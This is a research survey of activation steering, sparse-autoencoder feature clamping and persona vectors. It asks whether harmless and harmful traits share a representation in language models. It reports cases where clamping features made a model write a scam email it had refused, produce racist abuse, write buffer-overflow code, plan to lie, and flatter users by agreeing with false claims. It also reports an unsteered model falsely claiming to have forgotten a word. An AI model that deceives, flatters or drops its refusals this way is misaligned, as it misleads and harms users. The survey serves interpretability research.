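# Do harmless and harmful traits take the same form inside language models? The evidence from steering vectors, feature clamping and persona vectors

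## What it means for two traits to share a representational form

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its prompt or training. Researchers use it to control models and to study them. If changing some of those numbers makes a model flatter its user, they probably have something to do with flattery. The best-known demonstration dates from May 2024, when Anthropic put a version of its model Claude online for 24 hours that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's note on the demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked how to spend ten dollars would be told to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

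In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered character in much the same way. They made two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, malicious, sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user) or prone to inventing facts, and used the same procedure to make them humorous, passionate or helpless. A malicious model is more worrying than one that talks too much about a bridge, but in each case the intervention is a change to activations. Whether the harmless and harmful traits are the same sort of thing inside the model depends on which of at least four meanings of "the same" we use.

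### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which a layer does not replace the list it receives. It reads the list, computes something and adds the result. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write its state after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

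h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the list the token starts with, and the two terms in each bracket are what the two parts of a layer add. The attention part consists of a few dozen attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token to another. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately and is often involved in recalling facts. Because the result is a sum, a researcher can examine what one head contributed, or add a contribution from outside that every later layer will process along with the rest.

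### Concepts as directions

Three numbers fix a point in a room, and four thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but where lengths and angles work the same way. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so an activation that lies further along the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge has more to do with the bridge. A single activation lies more or less far along thousands of these directions at once, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). There can be more concepts than numbers in the activation, because a space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research behind the bridge demonstration, started from both the linear representation hypothesis and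 this idea. With so many concepts sharing the space, a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may also pick up other things that happened to vary with the trait, a problem that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false, because some models place the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because any counterexample can be counted among the concepts that are not directions. The survey proposes testing one concept at a time, for a given model, layer and set of texts. The concept is linearly represented there if some matrix W and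 offset b exist such that Wh + b predicts it from the activation h with an average error below a stated tolerance.

Whether a linear test finds a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. One example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear test for whether a square held a black or a white stone was right 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the test was for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The question of whether humour is a direction therefore can't be answered without specifying the kind of humour, the model and the text.

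### Adding a vector and measuring an angle

The steering operation itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. Researchers usually get v by subtracting the average activation over examples without the trait from the average over examples with it. Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, with h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0, 3, 4). At α = 0.5 the model continues from h′ = (2, 2.5, 2), and the trait should grow stronger. At α = −0.5 it continues from (2, −0.5, −2), and the trait should fade. The first number stays at 2 either way, so whatever it carries goes through unchanged.

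To compare two traits, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine of v = (0, 3, 4) and w = (0, 4, 3) is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, because the products of their matching entries sum to 24 and each vector has length 5. The cosine of v with (5, 0, 0) is 0 because the two are perpendicular, and with (0, 6, 8) it is 1 because that vector is v at twice the length. In steering, a step of length 2.5 along v also moves the activation 2.4 along w, even if that second change is unintended.

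Two directions picked at random in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. A cosine near zero is therefore expected for any two unrelated traits, but a cosine of 0.3 would need an explanation.

Comparing vectors by cosine also assumes that the scale of each coordinate is meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows where this assumption fails. The vectors (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, −3) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold turns them into (0, 30, 4) and (0, 40, −3), with cosine 0.98. At certain points inside an attention head, coordinates can be stretched like this and the change offset elsewhere, leaving the model's output the same, so an angle measured there gives no information about the model. This particular rescaling does not affect the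 residual stream, where trait directions are usually measured. Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a vector and a direction as interchangeable. In their 2024 study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues added a vector at its full length to make models refuse, and elsewhere used only its direction, which they removed from the activations. They reported both as evidence for one "refusal direction", though length matters only when the vector is added.

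### Four things two traits can share

Two traits share a *format* if the model represents each as a direction. To test this, we can check whether the direction sorts new examples correctly and whether adding it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Finding a direction proves little by itself, because the tools return one whatever the input. Subtracting one average from another always gives a vector. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, so it can only find directions. It found them for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophancy and deception, and some of that uniformity comes from the method. But the method doesn't explain why turning these directions up also changed the model's output to match.

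Traits with the same form can still emerge at different layers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) splits sycophancy into gushing praise of the user and agreement with claims the model knows to be false, and compares both with genuine agreement, where the user is right. In Qwen3-30B, all three behaved as directions. Praise was distinct by layer 8, but sycophantic and genuine agreement could be cleanly separated only from about layer 20.

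To test whether traits share a *location*, researchers repeat the measurement at every layer and head, then steer or switch off the parts one by one. Izawa and colleagues did this and found that, within each of their two main models, the same three heads were involved in all six traits. A shared layer is a much less specific result. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which linear tests and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28 for behaviours as varied as pessimism, refusal and truthfulness. Many other concepts also peak in the middle layers, so two traits that peak at the same depth may have nothing else in common.

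Two traits that share a location can still have different directions. If an attention head's output is 128 numbers long, for example, it can write to the residual stream in up to 128 mutually perpendicular directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and it can change greatly between layers of the same model. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.99 between sycophantic and genuine agreement in layers 2 to 10, but about 0.07 by layer 25. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer.

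The most demanding sense is a shared *causal role*, where the unsteered model's behaviour depends on both directions in the same way. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, since a concept can be easy to read off the activations even if the model doesn't use it to produce its answer. The natural test is to remove each direction from an unsteered model and see whether the behaviour stops. Suppose a model's jokes and insults both register along the same direction v, so their cosine similarity is 1. If removing v stops the jokes but not the insults, because the model produces insults by another route and v only reflects their presence, the two traits have different causal roles.

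Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report that warmth and sycophancy have similar directions. Steering against sycophancy cut the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0 and also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth raised warmth to 66.0 but left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5. Sycophancy may have failed to rise only because it started near its ceiling, so the influence may not run in just one direction.

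Successful steering does not prove that a vector plays a causal role in the model's own computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives evidence for this, although it tested small word tasks and not character traits. In a Llama model, the vector for a task moved the output towards that task with a normalised effect of 0.824, while four other directions of equal length had effects of at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, three of the other directions had larger effects (0.612 to 0.665) than the task's own vector (0.544). With the output labels swapped and the task unchanged, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. Adding the vector was therefore a poor substitute for the model's own handling of the task. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only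 form in which the model represents refusal, and may not capture all of it.

### Fixations and dispositions

A fixation is a topic or habit that keeps turning up where it does not belong. Golden Gate Claude's fixation on the bridge was induced by an outside intervention. A disposition is a tendency that a model shows across situations without anyone changing its activations. Whether a trait is harmless does not determine whether it is induced or a disposition. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that habitually mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the habit to rewards in training. This fixation is about as harmless as the one with the bridge, but the models had it as released, without any outside intervention.

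Any comparison of harmless and harmful traits needs to account for how each trait was produced. Golden Gate Claude differs from a model that became malicious through training in both the harmfulness of the trait and its origin. Its fixation on the bridge is better compared with malice produced by steering, and the goblin trait with malice produced by training.

A steered model may also be in an unnatural state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a proof that adding a random vector will almost surely push activations off the set they naturally occupy, then considers the harder case of vectors computed from averages of the model's own activations. If steering puts a model in a state that no prompt would produce, its behaviour there is uncertain evidence about its ordinary tendencies.

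How strongly a model shows a disposition can depend on how the prompt is framed, so a measurement made under one framing applies only to that framing. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) recorded sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases when the prompt had a casual framing, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it addressed the model as an expert.

### Harmless and harmful

"Harmless" and "harmful" classify a trait by its effects on people, which someone outside the model has to judge. Izawa and colleagues class malice, sycophancy and invented facts as safety traits, and humour, passion and helplessness as personality traits. This division is sensible but reflects their judgement. Helplessness could also count as harmful, because a chronically helpless assistant could do real damage to someone who needed help. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie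 and actually lying are different things. A deception feature may be active, for example, because the model is processing a novel about a con man.

Sycophancy falls between harmless and harmful traits. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study of how people perceive chatbots, found that it has three components. People saw obsequiousness as negative, excitement as positive, and uncritical agreement as neither in itself. Whether a trait is harmful also depends on the setting. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a model acting as a therapist, where warmth is part of the job but sycophancy could hurt the patient, even though the directions for the two traits lie close together.

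When a model repeats a user's claim, the reply is helpful if the claim is true and sycophantic if it is false, but the sentence pattern is the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues still found the two kinds of agreement well separated in the activations by layer 25. They had limited the comparison to questions the model could demonstrably answer correctly, so it had the information needed to distinguish them. Much harm depends on information a model doesn't have, such as who is reading and what they will do with the answer, and a difference of that kind cannot show up in the activations.

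## Clamping single features, from the Golden Gate Bridge to flattery and hatred

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, flattery, insecure code and racial hatred in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their experiments are therefore a natural starting point for comparing harmless and harmful traits. Earlier studies of this kind had used much smaller models. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from March 2024 and Anthropic has long since replaced it, although a preprint of the study appeared only in May 2026.

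### From an activation to a list of features

To compute a difference in means, researchers must first choose a trait and collect examples with and without it. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without doing either, using a large sample of a model's activations. Training produces a dictionary of directions that can be combined to approximate any of those activations.

The first part of an SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary:

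f_i = max(0, e_i · h + a_i)

Here h is the activation, e_i a list of learned weights and a_i a learned offset. Negative results become zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d_i (scaled to length 1) by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant offset b:

ĥ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

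Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_F)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose many activations contain the vector (0, 3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can rebuild it exactly, using strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary with the single direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, using a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single direction. If the vector recurs because many texts mention a certain bridge, the dictionary gains a feature for that bridge.

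The loss has no term for meaning or harm. Training adds directions for both flattery and a bridge to the dictionary because each recurs in the data and keeps the penalty down.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Features in the larger SAEs are more specific. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the medium one and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also have more features that are never active, about 65% of them in the largest, based on a sample of ten million tokens.

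The largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the text. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion live features. Failing to find a feature for a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, and a dictionary that covers many common concepts could easily lack a feature for a rare kind of dangerous behaviour.

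Features have no names, so researchers label them by looking at the texts on which they are most active, often using another language model to read the texts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature clearly fitted its label. It was the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language the team tried, and it responded to pictures of the bridge although the SAE had been trained only on text. The team also had Claude 3 Opus grade how well about a thousand activations of each of four features fitted the label. Strong activations fitted well and weak ones less so. But all four features represented harmless topics, namely the bridge, transit infrastructure, tourist attractions and brain science. For flattery, secrecy and scams, the team relied on a few top examples and on what happened when they turned the feature up.

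### Fixing a feature's strength

Clamping replaces the strength f that the encoder computed with a chosen strength c. Because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the reconstruction and the leftover error. They changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction and added the error back untouched. Everything except the one feature then cancels out:

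h′ = h + (c − f)d

Suppose a feature has direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and its highest strength in the data was 5. Clamping it at five times that value sets c = 25. On a token with h = (2, 1, 0) where the feature is inactive (f = 0), the clamp adds 25d, or (0, 15, 20), and the model continues from (2, 16, 20). On a token where the feature already has strength 5, the clamp adds only 20d, or (0, 12, 16). A steering vector would add the same amount in both cases.

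In practice, clamping a feature differs little from adding a steering vector. A feature is inactive on nearly every token, and on those tokens clamping just adds the vector cd, the clamp value c times the feature's direction d. Golden Gate Claude was an ordinary steered model whose direction came from a dictionary of features rather than from contrasting examples. Templeton and colleagues applied the clamp at every token, including those in the user's question.

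They expressed c as a multiple of the feature's maximum strength in the SAE's training data, and usually needed a multiple above 1 to see anything interesting. They suspected this was because related features normally become active together, whereas a clamp raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

### Nine clamps in one model

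The following examples all come from Templeton and colleagues.

| Feature | Dictionary | Clamped at | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 34 million | 10× | Identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 1 million | 5× | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Addition in code | 1 million | 5× | Gives 3 as the result of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
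| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | 5× | Calls the user a genius for an old saying |
| Unsafe code | 1 million | 5× | Writes a program with a buffer overflow |
| Secrecy | 1 million | 5× | Plans to lie to the user |
| Gender bias awareness | 34 million | 5× | Refers to a nurse only as female |
| Scam emails | 34 million | 10× | Writes a scam email where it had refused |
| Hatred and slurs | Unreported | 20× | Alternates racist abuse with self-condemnation |

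The first row became the public demonstration, which was online for 24 hours. People could ask the model for a love story and get one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not given the model a hidden instruction to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further.

Clamping a feature for flattering praise had a similar effect. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unsteered model replied that the phrase was well known and went back at least to the 1800s. With the feature clamped at 5×, the model accepted the claim and said it was humbled to be in such company. This one clamp produced both praise and agreement with a false claim, though Vennemeyer and colleagues later found separate directions for the two in other models.

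The harm in the unsafe-code example comes from a few characters of code. The unsteered program set aside enough memory for a piece of text plus the one extra byte that marks its end. The steered program left out the extra byte, so copying the text overran the space, and it also failed to release the memory afterwards. The addition feature, though harmless, also made the model get code wrong. The model gave the wrong number and falsely explained that the function returned a sum. A harmless concept in the wrong place can therefore produce a false explanation without any feature for deception.

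All nine examples use the same model, layer and operation, but not the same dictionary, so they are not quite a controlled comparison. They differ most clearly in whether the model had been trained against the behavior that the clamp produced. Claude presumably had no training against mentioning bridges, whereas Templeton and colleagues attribute its refusal to write the scam email to its training to be harmless. The prompt requested an email asking someone to send the user money, and with the feature at 10×, the model wrote one pleading for $1,000,000. We can't tell from one output whether the clamp overpowered the refusal or made the model continue as though a scam email were already under way, so that the refusal was never triggered.

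Clamping the hatred feature made the model produce a racist tirade, then denounce itself as a "deplorable bot" that people should remove from the internet, then return to the tirade. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving and wrote that it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". On that reading, the model would be resisting the hatred clamp, though it didn't resist the bridge clamp. But the self-condemnation was also full of contempt, so it may have come from the same hatred feature, now directed at the model. A single transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

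For seven features that steered successfully, the team also built simple steering vectors from the one or two examples that had led them to each feature. The simple vectors worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, self-improving AI, methamphetamine and errors in code. These results don't divide by harmfulness, since the vectors worked for gender bias, which is harmful, and failed for errors in code, a harmless concept. With so few examples per vector, the failures probably reflect noisy estimates more than anything about the traits.

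### What a harmful feature does in an unsteered model

Templeton and colleagues warn that a model with a feature for lying does not necessarily lie, and their results support this. When they asked the model how to synthesise methamphetamine, it began its answer with "I cannot". They estimated how much each feature had contributed to the word "cannot", and the largest contribution came from a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, violence, abuse and credit-card theft. This representation of harm helped the model refuse, so removing it to make the model safer might have weakened the refusal.

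Features about dangerous AI, ghosts and entrapment were active when the team prompted the model with questions about itself. This too could be innocent, because stating that developers trained the model not to be harmful may require the concept of a harmful AI.

The unsteered model could also say false things. When the team asked it to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, though its architecture makes that impossible. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the team clamped that feature at twice its maximum, the model gave the word and said it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Catching this falsehood might therefore require monitoring features without "deception" in their labels.

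These cases are more useful than most of the table for judging whether harmless and harmful traits share a causal role. Clamping a feature to ten times its natural maximum shows how the rest of the model responds to an extreme input, whereas the estimate for "cannot" concerns the feature's effect at its ordinary strength. The team also made a few such estimates for harmless concepts, and found that features for Kobe Bryant, Los Angeles and California helped the model name the capital of the state where Bryant had played. They made none for the flattery feature when the model was flattering someone without clamping.

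### Does hatred need a harder push?

The harmful traits in the table did not consistently take larger multiples than the harmless ones. Hatred took the largest, at 20×, but flattery, unsafe code and secrecy took the same 5× as transit infrastructure, and scam emails took the same 10× as the bridge. Except for gender bias awareness, features from the smallest dictionary took 5× and features from the largest took 10×.

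The multiples are also hard to compare across features, because each is relative to that feature's own maximum. A feature that peaks at 2 has a strength of 40 when clamped at 20×, while one that peaks at 10 has a strength of 50 at only 5×, so a smaller multiple can be a larger push. Templeton and colleagues did not look for the lowest value that worked in each case, so the published multiples are only the settings they used in their demonstrations.

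Part of the variation may come from how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, for 75 to 300 refusal-related features in each set-up, and compared it with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with closer neighbours needed smaller coefficients. They propose that a step along one direction also moves the activation along nearby directions, which strengthens the effect when those neighbours serve the same behaviour. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

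Crowding and the required coefficient are moderately correlated at best. The rank correlation was −0.546 in the larger Gemma model at layer 20, −0.288 in a smaller one at the same layer, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Crowding helped rank features by difficulty but was almost useless for predicting the actual coefficient. It also lost much of its predictive power in deep layers, and in Qwen3-8B it did not rank the features that responded.

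Crowding is unlikely to explain the 20×, because it makes features easier to steer. Templeton and colleagues list several features for slurs, racist claims and bigotry in their largest dictionary, and they found that features with related meanings tend to lie close together. If their hatred feature lies among these, it should need a smaller coefficient, going by the pattern in Khan and colleagues' data. Isolation could explain a larger one, but nobody has published a measurement of how isolated the feature is. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal, so they have no harmless features to compare. A proper comparison would take harmless and harmful features from one dictionary and measure how crowded each one is and the smallest push that gives each the same size of effect. For now, the 20× is not evidence that the model represents hatred in a different way from a bridge.

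### Side effects on social bias

The examples in the table are single outputs that the researchers chose to show. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported larger tests on the same model, covering 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, with steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model kept most of its accuracy on a general knowledge test between −5 and 5, and accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The paper refers back to the original method, which implies that its steering factors use the same unit as the earlier multiples. If so, the bridge, scam and hatred clamps all lie in the range where the model was losing its general abilities, and both the harmless and harmful demonstrations would show a somewhat damaged model.

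Within the safe range, the features often did what their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the model's rate of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47%. Other effects were less predictable. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The feature for gender bias awareness, which is active on discussions of bias against women, raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

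That last feature also shows that labels are a poor guide to which features are harmful. It activates on text that deplores the shortage of female professors, yet clamping it made the model's answers more biased. Anthropic's explanation is that it had selected features by the contexts in which they are active, and a feature's effect on the output may not match those contexts.

Features with benign labels also had wide effects. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered bias scores across nine categories, with a 17% reduction for age and 7% for disability, and "neutrality and impartiality" had a similar effect. Anthropic reasonably counted this as a success. But the neutrality feature affected several kinds of bias, just as a gender feature also shifted age bias, and we call that breadth a side effect when we dislike the result. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that changing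 the prompt had side effects of a similar extent to clamping.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, but researchers can closely imitate them on open models that have ready-made SAEs. In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using a dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They worked with features for subjects like coffee, tennis and lists, so their results bear mainly on harmless traits.

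The basic findings held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita before steering and with coffee after it. A feature for regret and sadness turned a sentence about the best thing that ever happened to the writer into a melancholy story. Steering produced chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones. It worked best in the middle layers, which supports Templeton and colleagues' choice of layer.

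Ronge and colleagues also found labeling errors that a quick check would miss. One feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff" and therefore on "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels. The researchers picked ten words to suit each label and expected each feature to respond most to its own list, but the features mostly did not.

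The strength of the steering also mattered. When the model completed a sentence about its favourite sport, steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at a coefficient of 2. Someone who had tried only the lower setting might have concluded that the feature represented sport in general, or that it did not work.

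Ronge and colleagues also object that a model may keep its accuracy within Anthropic's safe range of −5 to 5 because clamping has little effect there. This can't be true for some of the 29 features, since clamping them within that range caused large shifts in answers about abortion. The objection still applies to the features that caused only small shifts.

The coffin problem may also apply to the flattery feature. The texts that activated it most include dialogue in which courtiers and servants praise an emperor, a czar and a master. A feature that represented only this theatrical grovelling would have the same top examples, and clamping it would produce output much like the one Templeton and colleagues published, which ended with Claude humbled in the presence of an unmatched genius. The sycophancy that worries people in a chatbot is usually quieter, such as agreeing that a bad plan is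 sound. The clamping experiment did not test whether the same feature is involved in that behavior.

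## Persona vectors for harmful and harmless traits

Researchers build a persona vector from a written description of a trait, so they can target the subtler kind of sycophancy that a flattery feature may miss. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and others have since applied it to dozens of traits, from malice to hyperbole. Because the procedure is the same for every trait, harmless and harmful traits are easier to compare using persona vectors than using the clamping demonstrations.

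### From a description to a vector

The description can be short. For humour, Izawa and colleagues used two sentences about playful, light-hearted or witty language. In the original method, as summarised in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a leading language model then writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts), forty questions and a scoring guide. Twenty questions are for building the vector and twenty for testing it.

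In one pair of prompts for sycophancy, the first instructs the model to make pleasing the user its primary goal, and the second instructs it to put accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. Asking 20 questions once under each of ten prompts produces 200 responses. The original method sampled ten answers for each combination of prompt and question.

A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that did not follow their prompt. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, kept an answer only if it scored at least 50 both for the intended trait and for coherence. For each remaining answer, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of the response. The persona vector is then a difference in means:

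v = (average over answers with the trait) − (average over answers with its opposite)

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the trait was humour. Three answers written under humorous prompts have average activations of (4, 1), (6, 3) and (2, 2), and two written under serious prompts have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The answer at (2, 2) contains no joke, so the judge gives it a low score and it is excluded. The other two humorous answers average (5, 2) and the serious ones average (2, 1), so the difference, v, is (3, 1). Including the failed answer would have made the humorous average (4, 2) and v (2, 1), which is shorter and points in a slightly different direction.

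If the funny answers were also consistently longer, the vector would partly represent length as well as humour. The model also writes the examples itself, so this method only works for traits the model can be prompted to show. That is rarely a problem for humour, but a safety-trained model may refuse to write malicious answers, and if it refuses every time, there are no malicious examples to average.

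To test the vector, researchers add it at a range of strengths while the model answers the held-out questions, and the judge scores the answers. As with the clamps, the same setting can push harder for some traits than for others, here because the vectors differ in length. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided this by setting each push to a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Wu and Henriksson and the largest study of traits so far both used the raw vectors, so some of the differences they found between traits may come from vector length.

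Prompt quality seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) used a small Qwen model to write the contrasting prompts for standard personality traits, then steered Llama-3-8B with the resulting vectors. Steering scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for prompting.

### A map of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the procedure to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits describe how a clinician treats a patient, eight describe an elementary-school teacher, and nine describe an AI agent carrying out tasks. The other 19 are generic, including evil, sycophancy, humour, hyperbole and the "Big Five" of personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

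They steered each trait at several layers, with strengths from 0 to 2.5, and used two numbers to classify it. The baseline B is the trait's average score without steering. The gain Δ is the score at the highest strength minus the score at zero, averaged over the layers tested. That average includes layers where steering has little effect, so the gain at a trait's most responsive layer can be much larger than Δ.

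- A trait is *natural* if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is *steerable* if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores tending upwards at one layer or more.
- It is *intractable* if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the procedure gives no usable vector, for example because the model refuses to write the examples.

| Domain (number of traits) | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable | Mean gain, Qwen3-8B | Mean gain, gpt-oss-20b |
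|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Generic (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 21.4 | 11.3 |

The generic row for gpt-oss-20b adds up to 18 because Zeng and colleagues could not extract "evil" from that model by the standard procedure. Wu and Henriksson report results for an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b, so the failure may be specific to the setup Zeng and colleagues used.

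All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were natural in both models. A teacher's patience, gentleness and respect were also natural in both. The only steerable teacher traits were the expressive ones: playfulness in both models and passion in Qwen3-8B. Sycophancy, hallucination and impoliteness were steerable in both. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training makes desirable behaviour the default and that steering mostly brings out departures from it.

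A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. All six traits that were natural in both models were among the desirable ones: empathy, recognising strain in the relationship, containing strong emotion, owning mistakes, humility about one's knowledge, and trustworthiness. Six traits picked at random from the 17 would all be desirable about once in 1,800 tries.

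The seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance, which the psychologist had called desirable only in moderation, was steerable. Zeng and colleagues therefore count 16 matches out of 17. Their table implies that only nine of the ten undesirable traits were steerable, although they write that all ten were. It lists ten steerable clinician traits in each model, and one of these must be the exploratory stance. The remaining undesirable trait must have been intractable. The count of 16 still holds if a match only requires an undesirable trait not to be a default.

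The ratings come from a single psychologist, so they are a limited standard of good practice. They also describe how the models behave without steering. A model that shows empathy by default and rarely over-diagnoses has presumably learned to behave well, but it could still represent empathy and over-diagnosis as the same kind of direction.

### Is the split a ceiling effect?

A trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points, so under these definitions it counts as natural however the model responds to steering. This is a ceiling effect, in which a scale hides differences because scores are already near the top. A trait at 75 can gain up to 25 points, but it would need to gain a good part of that at most layers to average above 10. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b had a baseline of 76.0 and an average gain of 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions, though Zeng and colleagues count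 it as steerable.

They also found that they could usually predict a trait's label without steering. A rule based on the unsteered score, plus a check for refusals, gave the right label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). They propose using the rule to avoid a full sweep, which takes around ten hours per trait on one GPU. Some of the agreement is automatic, since the rule and the labels share the cut-off of 70. Traits that scored below 70 are more informative because their scores had room to rise. The published counts imply that Qwen3-8B had 32 such traits with a usable vector, and that 28 of them were steerable.

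Most people would consider at least 11 of the 19 generic traits harmless: humour, optimism, assertiveness, charisma, hyperbole, talkativeness, sombreness, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Only three of the 19 were natural in Qwen3-8B and none was intractable, so at least eight of the harmless traits must have been steerable.

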